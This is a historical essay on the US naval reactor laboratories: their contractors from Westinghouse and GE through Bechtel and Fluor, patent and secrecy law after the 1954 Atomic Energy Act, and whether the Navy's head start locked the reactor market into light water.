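Even at Bettis, which had a single mission, the staff did not work only on ships. In 1955 Shippingport overshadowed the laboratory's three naval projects. Bettis engineers were learning to build a civilian power station while their employer, Westinghouse, was preparing to sell one to the New England utilities. In practice, Bettis had one customer for both its naval and civilian work. Rickover controlled Shippingport as tightly as he did the submarine work, so he had little reason to see it as a distraction.

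Promotion was another route, and Weaver and Simpson both took it. In 1956, after Weaver's promotion, Rickover was still warning him about the staffing of Bettis, so Weaver apparently kept some authority over the laboratory. Westinghouse, like GE, therefore had an executive with both government and commercial responsibilities. The arrangement caused a long fight at GE but apparently little trouble at Westinghouse, where the managers had made their careers under Rickover.

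The AEC had more trouble than Westinghouse in benefiting from the naval work it was paying for. On his tour in September 1958, John McCone found that knowledge from the naval program was not reaching the rest of the AEC's reactor program. Stuart McLain had feared something like this in 1953. Westinghouse could gain experience from Bettis by promoting someone who worked there, but an AEC project under a different contractor had no such connection to the laboratory, and Rickover's people were busy.

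### The terms Bechtel accepted in 2008

Neither GE nor Westinghouse runs the laboratories now. By 2008 Bechtel, the engineering and construction company, was running Bettis, and Lockheed Martin was running Knolls. That September the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's laboratories, put both under a single contract with Bechtel Marine Propulsion, a company formed for the purpose. The contract, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2008), puts into writing much of what Rickover had obtained by pressure:

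| Subject | What Bechtel agreed to |
|---|---|
| Direction | Naval Reactors directs and approves all the work, technical and administrative. |
| Oversight | Naval Reactors has access to staff and audits, and Bechtel promptly reports problems, lawsuits and press inquiries. |
| Senior posts | Bechtel fills them from within the naval program. It may go outside only in exceptional cases, with prior approval. |
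| Transfers | Bechtel consults the government before moving staff from the program to other parts of the company. |
| Information | Bechtel uses data from the work only for the contract, unless the government approves another use. |
| Other work | The laboratories can do related work for other agencies and contractors if the government requests or approves it in writing. |
| Publicity | Bechtel submits material about the work for approval at least eight weeks before releasing it. |

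GE would have found several of these terms hard to accept in 1955. The publicity clause covers any promotional material that links the contractor's products to naval reactor work, even indirectly, and applies for twenty years from the start of the contract. GE would have needed permission under such a clause for its advertisement about the turbine at West Milton. The clause on outside work also removes a commercial incentive, because when the laboratories do a job for one of the department's fixed-price contractors, the payment goes to the government.

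The clause on transfers requires Bechtel only to "coordinate" with the government before transfers that management initiates. It does not clearly cover an engineer who resigns and applies for a job elsewhere in the company.

The most important change may be in the staff's relationship to the company. When Bechtel Marine Propulsion took over, it had to offer all the previous contractors' employees jobs at the same pay and benefits. The contract also makes it easier for staff to move between the program's main contractors without losing credit for their years of service. Westinghouse, by contrast, staffed Bettis in 1949 from its other departments, and some of those people later returned to the parent company as executives. Today the government can replace the company and keep the laboratory. Rickover could threaten to move a project from Knolls to Bettis, but if he had dismissed GE, he might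 have lost the staff too.

In the 1950s Bettis could draw on the know-how of Westinghouse's other divisions. The separation reduces that benefit, because a contractor that fills the senior posts from inside the program and stays out of the technical decisions has much less to offer.

Bechtel also earns little from the contract. In the fourth year, its fee was just under $7 million on estimated costs of $1.04 billion, or about 0.7 percent. Westinghouse received 5 percent in 1950, and even then it wanted the work mainly for the business it might lead to.

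### Fluor and NuScale

Fluor, another engineering and construction company, replaced Bechtel in 2018. It won an open competition for contracts with the Department of Energy and the Navy worth about $30 billion over ten years, according to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion*. Fluor created a subsidiary, Fluor Marine Propulsion, to do the work. The Department of Energy's part has since been extended by five years, to 2028, according to Defense and Munitions' *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*.

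The energy contract, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* of July 2018, has clauses on direction and control, personnel, private use of data and public release of information, with the same headings as in Bechtel's contract. It also has a clause headed "Separate Corporate Entity" and another on a plan for managing organizational conflicts of interest. Fluor agreed to take half the maximum fee, while Bechtel had taken 82.5 percent.

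The government's procurement regulations also set a general rule for such contracts. Under the heading *Organizational and consultant conflicts of interest*, they require "appropriate restraints" on dealings between the staff who operate an Energy Department facility and the contractor's parent company. The restraints must cover access to the facility, the transfer of technical information out of it, and any other advantage the parent might gain from the contract. In the 1950s Rickover had to fight GE over similar questions without a rule this specific to cite.

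In Fluor Marine Propulsion's *Management Plan* (2018), which is part of the contract, Fluor promised a "hands off" approach to the laboratory. The company had 56,000 employees, 18,000 of them in nuclear work, but it would lend people or systems only when the laboratory asked for them and Naval Reactors approved. The plan also refers to a "zero-tolerance policy" on poaching the laboratory's staff.

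Fluor went further with new recruits and gave the laboratory first choice. Promising graduates who wanted a career in the naval program would follow a separate path. After an evaluation period, the laboratory would either hire them or release them for other jobs at Fluor. Rickover had accused GE of taking engineers away from its laboratory.

These promises matter because Fluor also had a stake in NuScale, which was developing small pressurized-water reactors for commercial use. Naval reactors are also small pressurized-water reactors, so NuScale could plausibly use the laboratories' knowledge and staff. In this respect Fluor was more like Westinghouse in the 1950s than like an ordinary construction firm.

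The management plan presents NuScale as a qualification for the job. It lists NuScale's recruiting among Fluor's successes, with 24 specialist recruiters and a database of 17,000 applicants, and mentions its links with Oregon State University. It does not discuss NuScale as a possible conflict or set special rules for it. The ban on poaching and the limits on corporate involvement presumably apply to NuScale as they do to the rest of Fluor.

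Any special terms would fit better in the conflict-of-interest plan. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*, a web page with the contract documents, lists Fluor's management plan, performance guarantee and small-business subcontracting plan, but no conflict-of-interest plan. The public can therefore see that the government required Fluor to manage conflicts in general, but not whether it required anything specific about NuScale.

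## Who could use the results: patents, secrecy and published reports

Federal law determined who could use inventions made at Bettis. Until 1954 this hardly mattered commercially, because no private company could own a reactor. Once companies could, Westinghouse and GE stood to gain from rights to what their laboratories had developed at public expense, and their competitors had reason to oppose giving them those rights.

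### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 on 30 August after more than six months of bitter debate, including one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that Republicans and industry wanted private reactors, more declassification and more generous patent rules, while Democrats who favored public power feared that the bill would "give away" technology that taxpayers had paid for. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President* (1954) presented the law as a way to strengthen free competition and eventually relieve taxpayers of the commercial costs of atomic energy.

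The U.S. Congress still barred anyone from owning or building a reactor without permission, but the AEC could now grant that permission by issuing a license. A commercial license could last up to forty years. The AEC could issue one only after finding in writing that the type of reactor had "practical value" for industry. Until then, it could license a plant as research that might demonstrate such value. The government still owned the fuel. A reactor that a contractor built for the AEC, like the one at Shippingport, needed no license.

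Before granting a commercial license, the AEC had to ask the Attorney General whether the license would conflict with the antitrust laws. This review did not apply to research licenses, although the first companies to build plants were the most likely to need such licenses.

The Act also loosened secrecy. It directed the AEC to encourage the spread of technical information and to keep reviewing what it could safely release. Companies with reactor licenses could now get clearance for employees to see secret data even if they were not working on a government project.

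### Who owned an invention

Section 152 of the Act gave the AEC the rights to any invention useful in atomic energy that someone "made or conceived" under an AEC contract, whether or not the AEC had paid for the work. The rule also covered subcontractors and people with some "other relationship" to the AEC, a phrase that Congress dropped in 1961. A company did not lose the rights to an invention merely by making it while working under a license, according to the AEC general counsel's opinion in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Interpretation of section 152 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*.

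Anyone applying for an atomic patent had to state under oath how the invention came about. The Patent Office sent the statement to the AEC, which had ninety days to claim the patent. An applicant who disagreed could ask for a hearing and then go to court. Secret work also counted as prior knowledge, so a company could not patent something that Bettis had already done in secret.

The AEC could waive its claim. Olson, an AEC official, said at a 1959 hearing that contractors could get exclusive rights in what the agency called "outfields", presumably uses outside atomic energy. *Incentives & Awards*, a mid-1970s collection of government papers on patents, includes the exchange.

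The AEC offered free, nonexclusive licenses on the patents it owned to any American company that wanted them. By 1964 it had about 3,300 patents and had issued more than a thousand licenses, most of them to small firms. The patents came from all its programs, and only some would have come from naval work.

### Compulsory licenses

The AEC's patents covered only what its contractors invented for it. GE and Westinghouse could still patent what they invented with their own money, and their government work put them in a good position to do so. In February 1954 Eisenhower warned Congress that the few companies then in the program might build a patent monopoly and shut out others. He proposed requiring owners of important atomic patents to license them "for a limited period", and hoped that five years would be enough. The Joint Committee set aside most of the administration's draft but kept this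 idea.

Under section 153, a company that wanted to use someone else's patent could apply to the AEC. After a hearing, the AEC had to grant a license if it found that:

1. The invention was of primary importance in atomic energy.
2. The applicant's work depended on it to a similar degree.
3. That work was of primary importance to the purposes of the Act.
4. The owner would not license the patent on reasonable terms.

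The owner received a reasonable royalty but could not get a court order to stop the applicant from using the invention. The section at first covered patents whose owners applied before 1 September 1959. Congress extended this date four times, finally to 1 September 1979, the date in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code.

Representative Chet Holifield, the section's most persistent defender on the Joint Committee, argued that the government was paying for nearly all the research and that, without compulsory licensing, a company with an AEC contract would have an unfair advantage over one without. The AEC agreed. In 1964 Commissioner James Ramey told the committee that there were seven equipment companies but "only about two companies are really doing real well". He did not name them, but he presumably meant GE and Westinghouse.

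At an AEC conference in 1958, industry representatives and patent lawyers had generally opposed extending the section, while associations of public utilities and rural electric cooperatives had supported it. A letter on the 1964 extension argued that the section discouraged private enterprise and that repeal would bring more private money into research. Representative Westland could follow Holifield's reasoning where taxpayers had funded the work, but not for "a completely private operation". His objection was stronger because the AEC already owned the inventions its contractors made for it, so compulsory licensing mattered mainly for private ones. The AEC had the best answer, which was that many of the leading companies had gained their experience largely at public expense. A private invention might owe a lot to that experience even if no public money had gone into it directly.

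Olson said that the owner of such a patent lost only the power to stop others from using it, but that is a large loss for a manufacturer facing a direct competitor. The conditions were strict, and by 1964 nobody had used the section. In 1959 Holifield had wondered whether it was impractical or whether nobody had yet invented anything important enough. The AEC suggested that the section's existence might be discouraging abuse. The record does not show which explanation is correct, but GE invested in Vallecitos and Dresden while the section was in force, so it cannot have deterred all private spending.

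The first applications came from instrument makers. By 1969 the Picker Corporation wanted to use a patent on a medical gamma-ray camera. According to its application, the inventor, Hal Anger, had given the government exclusive rights to atomic uses of the camera in 1959. In 1962 he and the AEC replaced this agreement with a much narrower license, saying the first had been a mistake. Anger then licensed the patent exclusively to another company, Nuclear-Chicago, and both sued Picker. Picker wrote its application to win a dispute, but the events it describes show how an AEC decision to give up rights could leave one private company in control of an invention.

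In 1969 the committee also asked why the section was still necessary, since a consultant's report had found that heavy electrical manufacturers licensed one another's patents cheaply. The AEC replied that the report did not consider companies with no patents to offer in return. A newcomer could not trade patents as GE and Westinghouse could.

### Opening Shippingport

Free patents were of limited use to a company that could not learn how the technology worked. Hewlett and Duncan write that the AEC could declassify every aspect of Shippingport because the plant had no military applications. Its reactor descended from an aircraft-carrier design and used enlarged submarine components, but general knowledge about pumps and hot water presumably revealed little about how fast or how far a particular submarine could go. The details of the ships' reactors stayed secret for much longer. In 1974 Hewlett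 and Duncan still could not publish the engineering detail in the program's records, although they had access to all of them.

In 1954 and 1955, before Shippingport was finished, Bettis, Duquesne and Naval Reactors held four technical seminars for hundreds of engineers from AEC sites and private industry. Competitors could therefore learn about some design choices while Bettis was still making them. GE could plausibly have learned about uranium dioxide fuel at these seminars in time for its 1955 design of Dresden, but Hewlett and Duncan do not say which companies attended or what they heard about fuel.

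Westinghouse then released thousands of technical reports on the project. Hewlett and Duncan think perhaps no engineering project in history had been so thoroughly documented. The naval program also produced reference books useful well beyond Shippingport. Benjamin Lustman and Frank Kerze edited *The Metallurgy of Zirconium* (1955), and Theodore Rockwell of Rickover's staff edited the *Reactor Shielding Design Manual* (1956), a guide to calculating how much material must surround a reactor to stop radiation.

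The government also used the plant to advertise American technology. In the summer of 1958 a full-size replica of the reactor vessel dominated the American exhibit at an international atomic energy conference in Geneva, and a technical volume on the plant won a prize there.

After the plant started up, Duquesne ran courses in reactor safety and operation. Over six years it trained more than a hundred engineers and technicians from the United States and ten other countries. That was perhaps twenty people a year, enough to help staff a few early plants but a minor contribution compared with the thousands who went through the Navy's own schools and projects.

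Despite this openness, John McCone found in 1958, the year after Shippingport started up, that naval knowledge was not reaching the AEC's other reactor projects. The reason may be that the published material covered Shippingport, while much of the newest work at Bettis was by then on submarines.

### What the reports left out

The Joint Committee discussed the limits of publication in 1964, using pumps as an example. Holifield imagined that the government paid a million dollars to a company that already had patents and experience in making pumps, so that it could develop one twice as efficient. The question was who should own the result.

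Roland Anderson, a lawyer for the AEC, said that the agency tried to respect the knowledge a contractor brought to the job and to share with everyone what the contractor learned at public expense. But if the finished pump did not reveal how to make it, the contractor kept its original know-how. Anderson agreed that the contractor would also have an advantage over competitors because it knew about the new work first. Representative Bates was more worried about the contractor, whose competitors would benefit from skills they had not paid to develop.

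Westinghouse was in much the same position with its sealed coolant pumps. A competitor could read about them but would still have to learn how to build them. It would also have to find suppliers that could meet published specifications, which Westinghouse had spent years doing with the Navy's money.

Reputation was even harder to share. Hewlett and Duncan write that Shippingport's good performance impressed American industry more than optimistic cost estimates could have, and that the public firmly associated Westinghouse with the plant. Westinghouse was the only manufacturer that could tell a utility it had designed the reactor, although any manufacturer could study the plant.

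Di Nucci (2019), in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*, argues that companies in the naval program gained a commercial advantage from this kind of experience. She includes GE, even though its sodium reactor failed. Her argument is convincing for Westinghouse but weaker for GE, whose boiling-water reactor came mainly from Argonne's civilian experiments. Still, running Knolls must have taught GE something about managing reactor projects.

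Competitors only partly caught up. In 1969 the AEC's general counsel, Joseph Hennessey, told the committee that competition had broadened in some areas of nuclear manufacturing but remained very narrow in others. By then companies had been able to use the AEC's patents and read the Shippingport reports for years, so lack of access to patents or published information probably explains little of the remaining gap. Experience, suppliers and reputation are more likely explanations, as are the size and money that GE and Westinghouse had before either built a reactor. Some of the companies best placed to compete, such as Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, had also learned by filling naval orders.

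### An alloy invented at Bettis in 1956

Suppose a Westinghouse metallurgist at Bettis had invented a better zirconium alloy for fuel tubes in 1956. The AEC would have owned the invention because he made it under an AEC contract. Westinghouse could have asked the AEC to waive its rights. The AEC had little reason to do so for an alloy that every water-cooled reactor might use, though it might have granted the company exclusive rights in some other field, such as chemical equipment.

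Once the AEC had a patent, Westinghouse's commercial fuel department and GE could each have made and sold the tubes under a free license, and neither could have stopped the other.

Now suppose that the fuel department improved the alloy in 1958 with the company's own money and outside any AEC contract. Westinghouse would have owned the improvement:

| | Alloy from Bettis | Westinghouse's own improvement |
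|---|---|---|
| Owner | AEC, unless it waived its claim | Westinghouse |
| Could Westinghouse make and sell it? | Yes, under a free license | Yes |
| Could GE make and sell it? | Yes, under a free license | Only with a license from Westinghouse or, if refused, from the AEC, and probably for a royalty |
| Who could license others? | AEC | Westinghouse, or the AEC as a last resort |

If the Navy had wanted the alloy only for submarine cores, the AEC might have kept its composition secret. GE could then have used it only where the AEC gave its staff access, while people at Westinghouse would already have known about it. Even after the AEC released the information, GE would have had to learn how to melt the alloy and roll it into tubes.

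An invention could also be hard to assign to one column. If the metallurgist had moved from Bettis to the fuel department in 1957 with a half-formed idea, ownership would have depended on when he "conceived" the improvement. The AEC would have had the sworn statement as evidence, but the metallurgist, who knew the answer best, worked for Westinghouse.

### Rickover's testimony and the Bayh-Dole exception

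Rickover took a strong interest in government patent policy and appeared before the Senate's patents subcommittee in June 1961 (U.S. Senate, *National Patent Policy*, 1961). Many agencies were more generous to contractors than the AEC and let them keep exclusive rights to inventions that taxpayers had paid for. In *Government Patent Policy*, Rickover argued that this concentrated economic power in large corporations, slowed the spread of technology, cost taxpayers money and hurt small business. He wanted the government to own such inventions and let any American citizen use them.

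The AEC already did something close to this, yet by Ramey's account only about two reactor manufacturers were doing really well. Government ownership therefore did not prevent concentration, though it may have limited it, since exclusive patents would have given the leading companies another advantage over newcomers.

In *University and Small Business Patent Procedures Act*, Rickover (1979) discussed a bill that would let small businesses and universities keep title to almost all inventions they made under government contracts. In 1980 Congress passed a version of the bill, now known as the Bayh-Dole Act after its two main sponsors.

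The Act has an exception for the naval laboratories, in section 202 of title 35 of the U.S. Code. An agency may limit a contractor's right to keep title to inventions when the contractor runs an Energy Department facility "primarily dedicated to that Department's naval nuclear propulsion or weapons related programs". Under the present wording, which dates from 1984, the limit may cover only inventions that come from those two programs.

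The exception matters less for large companies, because Congress wrote the Act for small businesses and universities. The U.S. Code still contains the AEC's old rule that the government owns atomic inventions made under its contracts unless it waives its claim. For naval propulsion work, the Code also lets a contractor ask the Secretary of Energy for a waiver.

If someone at Bettis invented the alloy today, Fluor would therefore not own it but could ask for the rights, much as Westinghouse could in 1956. A competitor's position has changed more. If a company improved the alloy with its own money and refused to license the improvement, competitors could no longer apply for a compulsory license under section 153, which does not cover patents filed since September 1979.

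## Whether the naval head start decided the reactor market

Every commercial power reactor now running in the United States is a light-water reactor, as are more than four-fifths of those elsewhere. The US Navy paid for much of the early work on this type, so its choice of reactor for submarines may also have determined what electric utilities built, and it may not have been a good choice for them.

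### Cowan's lock-in argument

The economist Cowan (1990) makes the best-known case for this view in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, which argues that light water dominates largely because the Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more, while Westinghouse and GE had finished or started only eight power reactors in America and Europe. Light water had a long lead when utilities began to buy reactors in large numbers, and it was entrenched by the time other types were ready, even though it was widely considered inferior.

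The argument depends on increasing returns, meaning a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Nuclear power had several sources of increasing returns.

One was learning by doing. Builders and operators improve with practice, so later plants should cost less and run better. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing a second cut it by another 4 percent.

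Uncertainty also favored the reactor type with the head start, because nobody could know how good a type was until someone had built and run it. Cowan compares choosing a reactor type to playing a slot machine with several arms, each with unknown odds. A gambler who does fairly well on the first arm has good reason to keep pulling it, and may never find out that another arm pays better.

Light-water reactors also benefited from network effects, meaning that they became more valuable to each owner as more utilities chose them. A utility with a light-water reactor could hire operators trained on similar plants and buy fuel tubes from several manufacturers, while the owner of a one-of-a-kind reactor had to solve most problems alone.

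Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the one to survive. This definition relies on hindsight, and it makes the claim that light-water reactors were inferior very hard to test, because no American utility ever built a large fleet of any other type.

### A worked example of a head start

Suppose that the cost of a plant falls by 20 percent each time the number of units built doubles. Design A cost 100 for its first unit, and eight have now been built. After three doublings, its cost is 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2. Design B cost 80 for its first unit, and only one has been built. B is cheaper than A at any equal number of units, but its cost would not fall to A's current 51.2 until the fourth unit.

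A utility that wants one plant can buy the ninth A for about 49 or the second B for 64. It buys A, which makes A cheaper still for the next customer. The table shows the cost of each new plant if all further orders went to one design:

| New order | Cost if all go to A | Cost if all go to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 49.3 | 64.0 |
| 3rd | 46.2 | 51.2 |
| 6th | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| 12th | 38.1 | 35.0 |
| 18th | 35.0 | 31.0 |

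B catches up with A on price at the sixth order. By then its buyers have paid about 32 more in total than they would have paid for A, and later savings do not make up the difference until the eighteenth order. A government planning thirty plants might accept the early losses, but a single utility would not, since most of the savings would go to others.

The outcome depends heavily on the rate of learning. With Zimmerman's estimates, completing two plants would lower A's cost only from 100 to about 84, so B would win at 80 without any experience. American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s, as designs grew and safety requirements multiplied. Such weak learning could not have protected light water from a clearly cheaper rival, so Cowan's argument has to rely more on uncertainty and network effects.

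Reactor sellers still expect costs to fall with experience. Cameco, a Canadian uranium company that owns 49 percent of Westinghouse, expects the construction cost of a project to fall from $20-26 billion to $14-17 billion after ten reactors at five sites, according to World Nuclear News' *Cameco announces IPO plan for Westinghouse* (2026). That is a drop of roughly 15 percent each time the number of projects doubles, but it is a seller's forecast.

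### Oyster Creek and the turnkey plants

In December 1963 a New Jersey utility, Jersey Central Power & Light, announced that GE would build it a 515-megawatt boiling-water plant at Oyster Creek for about $66 million. That was $128 per kilowatt, around half the price of Dresden eight years earlier. GE promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, which Cowan puts at 60 percent below the cost the AEC had quoted in 1962.

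GE sold Oyster Creek under a turnkey contract, agreeing to deliver a complete plant at a fixed price and to pay for any overrun itself. Westinghouse soon offered similar terms. By the usual count, the two companies sold thirteen turnkey plants, all by about 1966. They had badly underestimated construction costs, and later estimates put their combined loss at between $800 million and $1 billion. That was at least seven times what the government had spent on developing the submarine prototype and Shippingport.

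GE had a reason to sell below cost. John McKitterick, its vice president for corporate planning, later explained that the longer utilities waited, the more likely another technology was to overtake GE's. Mark Hertsgaard quotes him in *Nuclear Inc.* (1983). This is good evidence that GE's management believed in something like lock-in and was accepting losses so that GE's technology would be the one locked in. It also suggests that in 1963 GE did not consider the naval head start enough to win the market.

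The turnkey contracts had the effect GE and Westinghouse wanted. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations from 1962 to 1965, by Cowan's count, and then about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967. By then the manufacturers had stopped offering turnkey terms, so the buyers of most of those reactors bore the risk of cost overruns.

Buyers had little experience to go on. In their history *Light Water*, which Cowan cites, Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian point out that in 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. Buyers trusted the manufacturers' claim that the next, larger generation would be far cheaper, but it was badly wrong.

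Bupp and Derian agree with Cowan that light water reactors became dominant because they were accepted early in the United States. But in their account, the manufacturers won the market largely by making promises about plants nobody had yet operated. Naval experience made these promises believable, though it could not ensure that they were accurate.

### Britain and France give up gas cooling

Britain and France started with a different type of reactor, cooled by carbon dioxide, moderated by graphite and fueled with natural uranium. It needed no enrichment plant and could also make plutonium for weapons. Britain built 26 of these reactors, starting with those at Calder Hall.

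In 1965 Britain chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor, which uses slightly enriched uranium, over an American boiling-water design for its next nuclear stations. The first one ordered, Dungeness B, did not produce electricity until 1983. Britain built fourteen of these reactors and never exported one.

In 1974 the government chose another type, a reactor moderated by heavy water. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen, and absorbs very few neutrons. According to Cowan, Britain's atomic energy authority had judged as early as 1962 that this design had better prospects than light water. A 92-megawatt prototype had been running since 1967, but the government dropped the plan within four years of choosing the design. Britain's first pressurized-water station, Sizewell B, was based on a Westinghouse design and started up in 1995.

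France changed course sooner. Its national utility, Électricité de France, thought light-water reactors would produce cheaper electricity, while the atomic energy commission defended the gas-cooled reactor as a French design. In 1969 the government sided with the utility. Framatome, which held a license from Westinghouse, then began building what became France's fleet of 58 pressurized-water reactors. Another French company had a license for GE's boiling-water reactor, but the government abandoned that option in 1975.

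American policy had encouraged the change. In the late 1950s the United States offered to help finance reactors in the countries of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, but only types that had been tested in America. Cowan compares this to the turnkey contracts, since both reduced the buyer's risk only on light water. France had hoped to use Euratom to spread its own design. Cowan also describes how American utilities were reassured to see Europeans giving up their own technology, while the rush of orders in America reassured Europeans.

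The later record of the losing designs is mixed. Cowan notes that from the mid-1980s Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors were more reliable than other types, and that heavy-water reactors had on average produced a larger share of their possible output than light-water ones. But a few countries, notably Belgium and Sweden, ran light-water plants extremely well, so some of the difference is due to operators and regulators. Britain also waited eighteen years for Dungeness B, one of its gas-cooled plants, and good reliability does not make up for that delay.

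### Enriched uranium and other explanations

The strongest rival explanation is cheap fuel. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, and the United States had built enormous enrichment plants for its weapons program, so the AEC could offer civilian fuel on terms no other Western country could match. Canada, Britain and France had no such supply at first and began with natural uranium. In 1957 the magazine *Nucleonics* published a debate in which W. B. Lewis of Atomic Energy of Canada defended natural uranium and W. E. Shoupp of Westinghouse defended enriched uranium.

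This explains the differences between countries well. It explains less about what happened within the United States, because an American utility could also have bought enriched fuel for a reactor cooled by gas or sodium. It also partly overlaps with the naval explanation, since the Navy could use a small water-cooled reactor only because the weapons plants existed.

The end of the uranium shortage, which had little to do with the Navy, also helped light-water reactors. In the early 1950s officials thought uranium might stay scarce, which favored heavy-water reactors and above all breeders. By the 1960s miners had found plenty. Light-water reactors extract only a small part of the energy in their uranium, but cheap uranium made that waste tolerable.

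It is also not true that the AEC supported light water alone at home. It helped pay for civilian plants of several other types, and utilities did pull some of the other arms:

| Plant | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hallam, Nebraska | Sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated | Closed in 1964 after trouble with the moderator |
| Piqua, Ohio | Cooled by an organic liquid | Closed in 1966 |
| Fermi 1, Michigan | Fast breeder | Part of the fuel melted in 1966 |
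| Fort St. Vrain, Colorado | Cooled by helium | Ran poorly and closed in 1989 |

Defenders of light water can argue that the alternatives were tried and failed. Cowan's side can reply that each was tried only once, on a utility's schedule and with a utility's money, while the Navy had found and fixed the faults of pressurized water over a series of ships. Much of the disagreement is over this point, and the record does not settle it, because good designs at an early stage leak and break down just as poor ones do. But GE's sodium reactor for the *Seawolf* had a laboratory, a prototype and a determined customer, and it still lost to pressurized water, so it is not safe to assume that the other alternatives would have succeeded with more support.

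Light water may also simply have been a good choice. In 1954 Theodore Stern summarized cost studies of several reactor types for *Chemical Engineering Progress*. The studies estimated the cost of electricity at 6.4 mills per kilowatt-hour from a boiling water reactor, 6.5 from a fast breeder, 6.8 from a pressurized water reactor and 10.3 from a sodium-graphite reactor. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might lie within the margin of error. The AEC's own economic ranking that year had put boiling water third of five and pressurized water last, and the disagreement shows how little anyone knew about reactor costs.

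The Soviet Union is a partial test because it developed reactors without American licenses and also made pressurized water one of its two main types. But it had a fleet of nuclear submarines with pressurized-water reactors too, so its choice is equally consistent with technical merit and with a naval head start of its own.

*Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, criticizes lock-in arguments in general. It counts a choice as an economic failure only if people could have avoided the mistake at the time at an acceptable cost, not if the choice looks regrettable only in hindsight. By that test the case against light water is weak, because no utility in 1963 had good evidence that another reactor type would be cheaper. The best candidate for an avoidable mistake is the AEC's refusal in 1953 to spend a few months comparing designs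 before it committed to Shippingport. But the comparison would have been on paper, and its results would probably have been as uncertain as Stern's.

The Navy probably decided which reactor was ready first. That was a large advantage once utilities started to buy, but cheap enriched fuel and the turnkey contracts also helped greatly to turn that advantage into a near-monopoly. No one has proved that a better design lost. Heavy water has the strongest claim, because Canada's utilities ran it successfully for decades. Their success also shows that the lock-in was never complete, since a country with its own program and a different fuel supply could avoid it.

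### The other naval suppliers

The Navy's influence on the reactor type is easy to confuse with its influence on which companies sold it. Westinghouse and GE ran the two naval laboratories and led the market, but two other firms also sold large light-water reactors in the United States for many years. Around 2010, when the country had 104 operating power reactors, the suppliers divided them as follows:

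| Supplier | Naval work | Commercial type | Reactors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Ran Bettis | Pressurized water | 48 | 46% |
| GE | Ran Knolls | Boiling water | 35 | 34% |
| Combustion Engineering | Made vessels and a submarine reactor | Pressurized water | 14 | 13% |
| Babcock & Wilcox | Made steam generators and cores | Pressurized water | 7 | 7% |

Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering, and Babcock & Wilcox had all worked for Naval Reactors. Cowan writes that the Navy drew Combustion Engineering into light-water reactors, and that the company developed the reactor for the *Tullibee*, a small submarine launched in 1960. Babcock & Wilcox made far more cores for the standard attack submarine than Westinghouse's fuel department did. It had also sold a pressurized-water reactor to the New York utility Consolidated Edison in 1955, the year of General Electric's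 Dresden contract.

Naval work thus helped several companies enter the reactor business, not only those that ran laboratories. Naval experience may have been close to a requirement. Allis-Chalmers, a heavy-machinery maker with no comparable role in the naval program, built two small boiling-water plants in the 1960s and then left the market. But one failure is weak evidence, and Allis-Chalmers was also much smaller than GE.

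GE's success suggests that experience with the Navy's pressurized water design did not decide the reactor market on its own. If it had, the three companies that sold pressurized water reactors should have outsold GE, which sold boiling water reactors. GE finished second, well ahead of Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, which knew the naval design much better. Unlike those smaller firms, GE and Westinghouse had sold turbines and generators to utilities for decades and could absorb losses of hundreds of millions of dollars on turnkey plants.

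The Navy therefore influenced utilities' choice of light-water reactors more than their choice of supplier. Westinghouse gained the most from both influences. GE's wealth and long-standing customers probably helped it more than its work at Knolls did.

### What became of the two businesses

The American market collapsed in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and the cost of plants kept rising. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 and ordered none between 1978 and the 2000s.

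Westinghouse got into trouble three times by promising a fixed price for something whose cost it could not control. The turnkey plants came first. It had also promised utilities uranium at set prices to make its reactors easier to sell. When the market price rose several times over in the mid-1970s, it announced that it could not deliver, and the resulting lawsuits took years to settle. In 2017, overruns on four reactors of its newest design, the AP1000, in Georgia and South Carolina drove it into bankruptcy.

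The old Westinghouse electrical company bought the broadcaster CBS in 1995 and took its name. Its commercial nuclear business was sold to British Nuclear Fuels, a state-owned company, in 1999 and to the Japanese manufacturer Toshiba in 2006. Brookfield, a Canadian investment group, bought Westinghouse out of bankruptcy in 2018. In 2023 a partnership of Brookfield and Cameco acquired it in a deal that valued it at about $8 billion, World Nuclear News reports. Bechtel had meanwhile taken over the Bettis laboratory, where the reactor business began, so today's Westinghouse does not run it.

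In 2000 Westinghouse also took over what had been the reactor business of a rival, Combustion Engineering. Babcock & Wilcox sold no more commercial reactors after the 1979 accident at its Three Mile Island plant, but its successor, BWX Technologies, still makes naval reactors.

GE gave up Knolls in 1993, when it sold its aerospace business to Martin Marietta, which later became part of Lockheed Martin. GE kept its commercial reactor business and merged it with Hitachi's in 2007. The business now belongs to GE Vernova, the energy company that GE spun off in 2024. Its main product for new plants is a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor, and the first is under construction at Darlington in Ontario.

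Westinghouse has remained much more prominent than General Electric in new plants. Camacho (2026), in *US nuclear giant Westinghouse files for IPO*, credits it with all five reactors built in the United States since 1989. (Seven have been connected to the grid since 1990, all of them also Westinghouse designs.) Cameco says 57 percent of the world's 417 operating reactors use Westinghouse technology. That figure must include many plants built by others, such as Framatome's in France, and it shows how much of the company's reach came from licensing.

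### What the public got back

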